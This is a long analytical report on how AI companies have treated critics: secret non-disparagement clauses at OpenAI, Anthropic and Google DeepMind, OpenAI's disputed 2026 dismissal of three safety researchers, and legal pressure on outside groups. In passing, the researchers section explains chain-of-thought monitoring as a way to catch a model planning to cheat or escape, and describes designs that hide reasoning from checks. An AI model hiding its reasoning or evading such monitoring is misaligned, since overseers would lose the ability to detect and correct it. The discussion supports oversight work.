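Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". In an internal message leaked to Vox, Kwon told employees that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and that it was his fault it had gone on so long.

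The documents complicate both statements. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the founding documents that gave the company wide power over equity. When Vox asked how those clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

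Altman's signature proves only that he had the chance to know what the documents contained. Chief executives sign many long documents, so his account may be true, although these clauses were unusual enough that a lawyer would be expected to mention them. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter he signed stated the condition in a single sentence. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI elsewhere claimed to have noticed the problem in February, and that Piper found the same language in papers Lightcap signed on 29 April. On either account, the company kept using the terms after someone there knew they were a problem.

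Altman's assurance about clawbacks was also narrower than it sounded. A company can truthfully say it has never taken away someone's shares even if it bars that person from every sale of its shares.

#### The release

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

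Under a mutual non-disparagement clause, each side promises not to disparage the other. Such clauses are more likely when the departing person has enough leverage to negotiate one. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, had one. If so, OpenAI and the head of its closest competitor may not be free to criticise each other. Nobody had confirmed this at the time, and a term forbidding disclosure of the agreement could have prevented either side from doing so.

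Mowshowitz also doubted that the release was legally binding, since it stated an intention and OpenAI received nothing in return. The release did not mention tender offers either. When Vox asked about tender offers for former employees who refuse to sign, the company said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. That answer addressed people who join competitors, not those who refuse to sign.

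### Anthropic, mid-2024

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had similar agreements. Citing private information, he said he was confident that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no case of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

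Some readers first thought he meant every employee, so he clarified the wording. One current employee had checked their own contract and found no such term. Another commenter pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had not seen their agreement until they left. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered them such a deal.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had by default put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

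Habryka objected strongly to the word "unclear" because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade the signer to mention the clause. He said the statement looked like a lie. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had spent six months at Anthropic in 2022, then published the wording of his own agreement. According to *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, both parties had to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential.

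Habryka was right about that agreement, at least, since nobody could read those words as permission to mention it. McCandlish may not have lied, because a cofounder may not know the text of every severance agreement, and some may have been vague. When pressed further, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, which indirectly conceded that it had.

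Nanda's account is also the best evidence of how Anthropic treated people who signed. Anthropic paid him cash to sign and did not threaten anything he had already earned, though he had no equity to threaten. It also paid for an independent lawyer it had recommended to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him, and it was willing to pay for a lawyer of his choice instead. The non-disparagement clause was mutual and explicitly exempted protected disclosures under British law, reports of crime to the police and reports to regulators. Even so, Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the agreement down. When he asked, Anthropic released him from both the ban on criticism and the secrecy requirement. He then called himself broadly a fan of the company, but criticised its willingness to advance AI capabilities without clearly explaining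 its position.

Anthropic's general promise was narrower than the one it gave Nanda. It allowed everyone who had signed to say so, and it promised not to enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise its lobbying or its treatment of staff would still have to guess whether the promise covered them. Neither of McCandlish's comments settles this, though he invited people with concerns about their agreements to write to the company. Another commenter asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own practice in May, when many people were discussing OpenAI's. The question was fair, because Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June but said so publicly only after Habryka's post.

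### Google DeepMind, October and November 2026

Two years later, two researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries made a third set of terms public. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that in principle she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch wrote that it made no exception for protected disclosures. He also said that he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

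Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post saw one with no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. One employee told the Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

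On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google's terms for new hires no longer included the part that applied after employment ended. New hires therefore still may not disparage Google while they work there, and people who joined earlier still have the lifetime clause in their contracts. Current staff asked the company to amend those contracts too, but by early December there was no sign that it had agreed.

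It is hard to know how much criticism the clause prevented. Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026). Liguori described colleagues who feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google answered that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Some employees discovered the clause only after Liguori's interview, so it cannot have deterred them before then. Before October, they may have been more afraid for their careers than of a lawsuit. The clause could well deter more people now that they know about it, unless they trust the executive's assurance.

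### Whether such terms are standard

In their replies, the companies in effect argue that terms like these are standard, that nobody enforced them, and that the law already cancels the harmful parts. No company has made all three arguments in one place.

Non-disparagement terms are common in severance agreements. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic, a start-up founder reported that both severance templates they had been given, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder said companies use non-disparagement clauses because they often can't answer a dismissed employee's complaints without exposing personnel matters or inviting a lawsuit, and keep the terms secret so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same money.

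These are reasonable aims, but a much narrower contract would achieve them. Another commenter suggested that a company could pay a former employee not to complain about their own dismissal, and let them say openly that they had accepted the deal. The former employee could still criticise the company years later using public information.

OpenAI's terms went well beyond the usual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Mowshowitz spoke to someone who writes employment agreements and had contacted him to defend OpenAI before reading Piper's article. This person thought anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and would have been surprised if Anthropic did not use such clauses. But they considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable, as 21 days would have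 been more typical. They also would not defend using a release of claims to impose a secret, lifelong ban on criticism.

These terms are better judged by what a person loses by refusing them than by what other companies do. Nanda could have declined Anthropic's offer and kept everything he had earned, so the company was buying his silence. An OpenAI employee who declined stood to lose pay for work already done, which made the offer a threat. At DeepMind the clause was in the employment paperwork, so refusing it might have meant turning down the job, and a new hire has little idea what they may one day want to say. Buying silence is the least coercive of the three, but the company still uses money and the prospect of a lawsuit to suppress criticism, and the public loses the information without compensation.

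Two of the companies have abandoned this part of the defence. Anthropic said that even its routine use of the terms conflicted with its mission, and OpenAI said that the language in its exit documents did not reflect its values.

### Promises not to enforce

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, and Google says it does not enforce its clause against former employees. Nobody has produced a counterexample. But a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out, as the expected-cost model shows. A term that forbids its own disclosure also makes such claims hard to check, because anyone OpenAI had quietly pressed to keep their promise would have had to break it to complain.

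A promise not to enforce a clause is also weaker than deleting it, as Spider's Web observes of Google. New managers may abandon the promise, or the company may make an exception for a particular critic. A former employee might be able to hold the company to its word through *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine that English and American courts sometimes use to stop a party from going back on an assurance that someone has relied on. But she would have to win that argument against a much richer opponent, and the prospect might be enough to keep her quiet.

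Google could easily remove the doubt. Under English law, it could release everyone by deed, a formal document that binds the company even if the employees give nothing in return, without renegotiating each contract. OpenAI's release had faults, but the company wrote to its former staff within a week of Vox's first report. Defamation law already covers false accusations, which Google might otherwise want the clause for. If Google does not intend to use the clause, its main remaining effect is to discourage criticism from people who don't trust the assurance. Similarly, a DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

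### What the law cancels

Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. According to IBTimes UK, a disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a failure of a specified kind, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. The law sets stricter conditions for going to a newspaper than for telling the employer or a regulator.

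The phrase "in so far as" limits the protection, because the rest of the clause stays in force. Suppose a DeepMind engineer has test results showing that a model gives users working instructions for a nerve agent, and her managers ignore them. She has a good case that reporting this is a protected disclosure, whatever her contract says. Her colleague thinks that Google should not sell AI to armies and that its leaders have betrayed their principles. Section 43J probably doesn't protect him, because he is expressing an opinion about decisions that may be lawful. Much of what Liguori told the BBC was of this second kind.

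American securities law has a similar gap. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

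These are allegations, but they concern the weakest part of OpenAI's answer about enforcement. Threatening to enforce an agreement can itself violate the rule, so it would not help OpenAI to show that it had never punished anyone. The rule is narrow, though. It would protect an employee who told the SEC that her company had misled investors about its safety testing, but not one who posted the same accusation on LessWrong.

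OpenAI's agreement may have been invalid for a simpler reason. *Call for Attorneys* argues that, with two caveats, it was "completely unenforceable", because contract law generally doesn't let one side add surprising new terms without promising something in return. The writer had not seen the contracts or researched California law, so this is an informed guess. Even if it is correct, it would not have helped much with tender offers, because OpenAI could exclude someone from a share sale without going to court, and that person would have had to sue.

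The legal defence also depends on employees knowing the law. Research on noncompete clauses suggests that many do not, and that unenforceable terms still affect their behaviour. A company that wants staff to know their rights can state those rights in the contract, as Anthropic did for Nanda in a single sentence. Kirsch says that Google's clause had no such sentence.

| | OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic (2024) | Google DeepMind (2026) |
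|---|---|---|---|
| Where the term appeared | Exit agreement | Severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts | UK employment paperwork |
| Duration | Lifetime | No end date in the clause Nanda published | Lifetime |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal the agreement | Some signers could not reveal the agreement | No self-concealing term reported |
| Penalty | Threatened loss of vested equity or exclusion from share sales | No threat to vested equity alleged; signers received severance money | No specific penalty reported |
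| Remedy | Removed from standard exit papers; most former staff released, except where the clause was mutual | Removal from standard agreements; all signers free to reveal them; no enforcement over safety concerns; Nanda fully released | Post-employment ban removed for new hires only; promise not to enforce it against former staff |

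## Dismissing staff who speak out or work with outsiders

A dismissal is harder to judge than the written terms of a contract, because much depends on why the managers acted, and they rarely write that down. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for pressing safety concerns and working with outside groups. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. By early December, neither side had published enough to prove its account.

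### Retaliation, pretext and mixed motives

Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern. Employers who retaliate often give a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, to make the punishment look justified. But some don't, as when a manager openly fires someone for criticising the company. A pretext can also hide a different motive, as when a manager invents a performance problem to make room for a friend.

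Enforcing a confidentiality rule does not count as punishing an employee for speaking out or working with outsiders, as long as the rule already existed and the employee could have known about it. The employer must also be willing to dismiss someone who reveals the same information while praising the company.

Showing that an employee broke a rule doesn't prove that the company fired them for breaking it. If ten people use an unapproved messaging app and the company fires only the one who had complained about safety, it chose that person because of the complaint.

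Managers may also have mixed motives, such as anger about a leak and weariness with the suspect's objections, and may not know which weighed more. The US Supreme Court considered mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had phoned a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor, but the board could still win by showing that it would have let him go anyway. That case concerned a public employer and the Constitution, and private employees depend on other laws. It is still useful to ask whether the dismissed OpenAI employees would have kept their jobs if they had done the same things with the information but had never pressed the company on safety.

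### The three researchers

Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. A petition calling for pacing gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

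All three cared about a technical issue called monitorability. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Researchers can read these steps to catch a model planning to cheat or escape, and OpenAI's investigators read them after the Hugging Face attack. A different design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which could make it more capable but much harder to check. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging the industry to preserve readable reasoning. Wang was a co-author, along with leading figures from several AI companies.

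The dispute over new designs intensified in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

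The three also shared their opinions publicly. Mowshowitz collected some of their recent posts on thezvi. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%, and Wang warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak, and its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers.

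The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the three had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. The three say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and don't know who the source was.

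Korbak had an ordinary reason to talk to Greenblatt, because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says they talked on OpenAI's Slack as well as on Signal. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. They also delete the record that would show whether anyone leaked a secret, so OpenAI had reason to be frustrated. An innocent employee cannot use that record to clear himself either.

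The researchers describe different explanations for their dismissals. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", which is a narrower complaint. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. Both men also say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

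Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with evaluators. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it after she asked nearly a year earlier. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake in September and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it must have objected to something Wang did with that access, but it has not said publicly what.

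### The letter and OpenAI's replies

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. It is a mild document, full of praise for former colleagues, and asks for nothing on the researchers' own behalf. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company.
2. It should keep its most advanced models monitorable, and not adopt designs that make monitoring harder while safety depends on it.
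3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts.

Under the third recommendation, they also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access.

OpenAI first responded in an internal memo to staff, which it also gave to reporters. In the memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns and was very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It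 declined to describe the further breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him, unless the person who dismissed him explained it badly. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports OpenAI's claims that the three violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. None of these statements identifies a document, a recipient or a date.

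### What happened afterwards

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, or of a lawsuit by the three. California sued OpenAI in November, but that case concerns OpenAI's safeguards and the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

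The researchers' fear about METR came only partly true. OpenAI kept the partnership, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the access fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI answered that such assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

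The dismissals may not have caused the narrower terms. Mowshowitz quotes Balesni on thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, as saying that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements nowhere near what Altman had promised. So OpenAI was already resisting wide access while the three still worked there. This weakens the idea that it needed their dismissals as an excuse to limit access, but it is compatible with the more serious suspicion that managers wanted fewer people inside the company arguing for wider access.

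### Was it retaliation?

The argument that OpenAI dismissed the researchers in retaliation has three premises: they had criticised the company, the contact with outsiders that got them into trouble was part of their work, and OpenAI's reasons were unwritten and different for each person, as one would expect if it had decided on the dismissals first and found reasons later.

A general dislike of critics doesn't explain why OpenAI fired the three researchers. Nobody disputes that they were critics. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and Balesni has written that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. But criticism was common at OpenAI. Nearly 400 employees had signed the pacing petition,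 and there is no report that the company punished them as a group. Altman himself endorsed pacing in September.

A narrower motive is more plausible. A company might tolerate gloomy posts on X but object to employees who help outsiders investigate it, or who try to commit it and its rivals to avoiding a profitable design. The three had done more of this than almost anyone else at OpenAI. But Balesni says he understood that senior people supported his work on monitorability, and OpenAI's leaders say they agree with its aim. They could have supported that aim in public while resenting the person who kept asking them to act on it, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

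The second premise is strong for Korbak, whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR, and fairly strong for Balesni, but it does not apply to the reason Wang says she was given. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to outside evaluation. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it.

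But permission to talk to an auditor does not let staff share everything or use any app they like. Model designs are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. Anthropic, which has gone further than OpenAI in opening up to METR, also tells its staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions a man arrested only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging discussions in the company's meeting rooms. If Korbak or Balesni had described Astra's design to Greenblatt on Signal, many companies would have dismissed them, however useful their safety work was. Both deny doing anything of the kind.

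OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter says the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that the company was developing its policies as it went, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of METR's work caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. An employee in his position could easily have believed he was within the rules when his managers thought he had broken them. If so, the case was a dispute about unclear instructions, which is a poor reason to dismiss someone without warning, even if nobody meant to punish criticism.

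The third premise impressed many observers. In the podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the host, Wiblin, calls the stated reasons weak and finds it suspicious that they differed when the meetings were simultaneous. Both the different reasons and the simultaneous meetings could have an innocent explanation. One investigation can find different violations by different people, and a company that fears leaks will hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others. Lawyers may also have advised the company not to give written reasons, since a dismissed employee can quote them in court.

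Privacy explains OpenAI's lack of detail less well than the company suggests. A company has good reasons not to discuss a dismissed employee in public, but they don't prevent it from explaining the dismissal to the employee in private. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not because, he said, the dismissals were "pretextual". OpenAI may have feared that he would publish such a letter, and that an accurate description of the breach would reveal the secret it was trying to protect. But it could still have named the policy, the date and the kind of information.

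Outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim of a further breach. If the three did something serious that their letter omits, OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss them whatever they had said about safety. The letter mentions rumours that someone had shared a "board-level memo", and says OpenAI never raised it with them. Nobody has confirmed that this was the breach OpenAI meant. The timing also matters, because a breach discovered a week after the dismissals could justify them in hindsight but couldn't have been the reason for them.

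Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not invent the leak investigation as a pretext. A published article prompted it, an official announced it to staff, and the investigators questioned other people. But a genuine investigation can still lead to selective punishment, and OpenAI has offered nothing to rule that out. Neither retaliation nor misconduct has been proven. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, which would fit the known facts at least as well as either side's account.

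#### Evidence that would decide it

Comparing the three with the others who were called in may be the best test of OpenAI's account. If some of the others also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, what distinguished them? OpenAI's account would be much more credible if similar breaches had previously led it to dismiss people who had never spoken about safety.

The company also has dated versions of its policies on outside contact, so it could show whether Korbak broke a rule that existed when he acted. Server logs should show how often Wang opened the executive's messages and what happened to them afterwards. Messages between the managers who made the decision would reveal more, especially any from before 1 September. If a manager wrote in August that Balesni should be dismissed, that manager was almost certainly not reacting to an article published in September.

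A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce much of this evidence. An outside reviewer could read it without publishing any secrets, if employees could speak to the reviewer in confidence. In OpenAI's best-known internal inquiry, the review it commissioned of Altman's conduct after his brief removal in 2023, investigators gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

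### Earlier cases

In December 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had raised the objections and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions for staying. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. As a reason, it cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticized its treatment of women and minority staff. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived too late for proper review and had ignored relevant work. Those objections could have justified asking for changes to the paper, but they don't explain why Google ended her employment while she was still negotiating.

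Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's board, so Altman was not her employer. In October 2023 she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot. Altman complained to colleagues that the paper was dangerous for the company while American regulators were investigating it, the New York Times reported. He had a fair point that a director's criticism carries unusual weight, and in complaining he was only arguing his case. Transformer relays a more troubling allegation, that he then made one board member falsely believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner removed. If so, he was trying to get Toner off the board because of something she had published. The board dismissed Altman that November, he returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. A later review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate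 removal".

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is the closest to the dismissals of 2026. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that nobody outside knew what the information was. Aschenbrenner later said it was a brainstorming document on safety, without sensitive details, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said OpenAI had told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. If his account is accurate, this is a clear case of mixed motives, since the shared document gave the company an occasion to punish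 him and the memo made the punishment more severe.

| | Gebru (2020) | Toner (2023) | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Korbak, Balesni and Wang (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier criticism | Paper on language models; email to colleagues | Academic paper on AI companies | Memo to the board on security | Warnings about monitorability and the pace of development |
| Was outside communication part of the role? | Yes, publishing research | Yes, as an academic outside OpenAI | He says sharing such drafts was normal | Yes for Korbak; Balesni says he had authorisation; not at issue for Wang |
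| Company's stated reason | Accepted a resignation; objected to her email | Risk to OpenAI during an investigation | Leaking information | Mishandling sensitive information |
| How specific was it? | Named the email | Named the paper | Named a document, by his account | Named no document publicly; gave each person a different oral reason |

In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and the reason is also disputed. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported. A court or investigator could at least check an accusation this specific. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, adds that she had warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective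 enough.

These cases make OpenAI's 2026 denials less persuasive, but they do not prove that it retaliated again. They are also a biased sample, because reporters mainly cover dismissals of known critics.

### Reactions

Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. Casar, who later led the House Democrats' letter, said on the day of the first report that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. No one outside the company had yet seen evidence of what the three had done. Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, both former OpenAI employees, drew on their own experience. Mishkin said the dismissals undermined the companies' commitments on outside evaluation and would deter dissent. Sastry wrote that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget.

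Mowshowitz was also sceptical of OpenAI, but accepted that it might have good reasons it could not share. He thought a statement supporting open discussion was weak evidence, because OpenAI would have made one in any case. He would be persuaded by a signal that was harder to fake, such as OpenAI visibly protecting the careers of employees who keep criticising it.

He also noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented. They may have been afraid, known things that made them less sympathetic to the three, or been told by their employer to stay out of it. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is an interested party relaying anonymous remarks, but at least some staff probably feel this way. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody will explain can't tell which conduct to avoid. Their safest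 response is to avoid outside researchers altogether, even when the company has asked for those researchers' help. OpenAI could therefore have discouraged lawful criticism even if every accusation against the three was true.

### Rules for contact with outside researchers

Publishing clear rules would reduce this fear without requiring OpenAI to reveal anything about the three. The rules would have to start with a default. Anthropic tells staff to share information with METR except for listed categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's November arrangement with Apollo has the opposite default. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI has to be brought in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI says assessors can ask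 to speak to people who are not on the list, but an employee with information that is awkward for the company may not want it to know that she is the source.

The Anthropic approach is better for catching problems that managers have missed, and its exceptions can still protect the most valuable secrets. Each exception would need examples. "Architecture" might cover a diagram of a new model, but it is unclear whether it would also cover the statement that the model writes down less of its reasoning. That statement could help a competitor, but it is also what a safety auditor most needs to know. The rules should allow employees to tell auditors under contract about a design's safety consequences, even if employees may not describe how the design works.

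Employees would also need an approved channel for each outside group and a named person who must answer requests within a day or two. If the company forbids disappearing messages, it should say so in writing and provide a secure alternative. The rules should specify when investigators may ask to see a personal phone and limit the search to relevant conversations. These rules should not restrict legally protected reports.

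Finally, an employee accused of breaking the rules should get the accusation in writing and a chance to answer it before being dismissed, unless there is an immediate danger of a further leak. Even then, the company could suspend the employee's access and decide on dismissal later. Had OpenAI done this, Wang could have pointed to her request to the IT department, and Korbak could have shown his instructions for working with METR. The company could also have asked all three about the alleged board memo.

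## Subpoenas and public campaigns against outside critics

Although an AI company can't fire outside critics, it can force them to hire lawyers. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. A year later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people with ties to the AI industry joined a public campaign against him and the safety groups that agreed with him. Subpoenas use legal power, whereas a hostile post on X is usually just speech, even when someone has paid for it.

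### Third-party subpoenas and SLAPPs

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can collect evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party's lawyer can send a subpoena to someone outside the case without asking the judge first. The subpoena may cover only information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case.

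A recipient who objects in writing, normally within 14 days, can keep the disputed documents unless the other side gets a judge to order compliance. The recipient can also ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. The lawyers usually negotiate before going to a judge, so the first version often covers more than anyone expects to receive. Campaign groups have an extra defence. Since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining a civil rights group's membership lists, courts have wanted a stronger reason before they expose a group's supporters.

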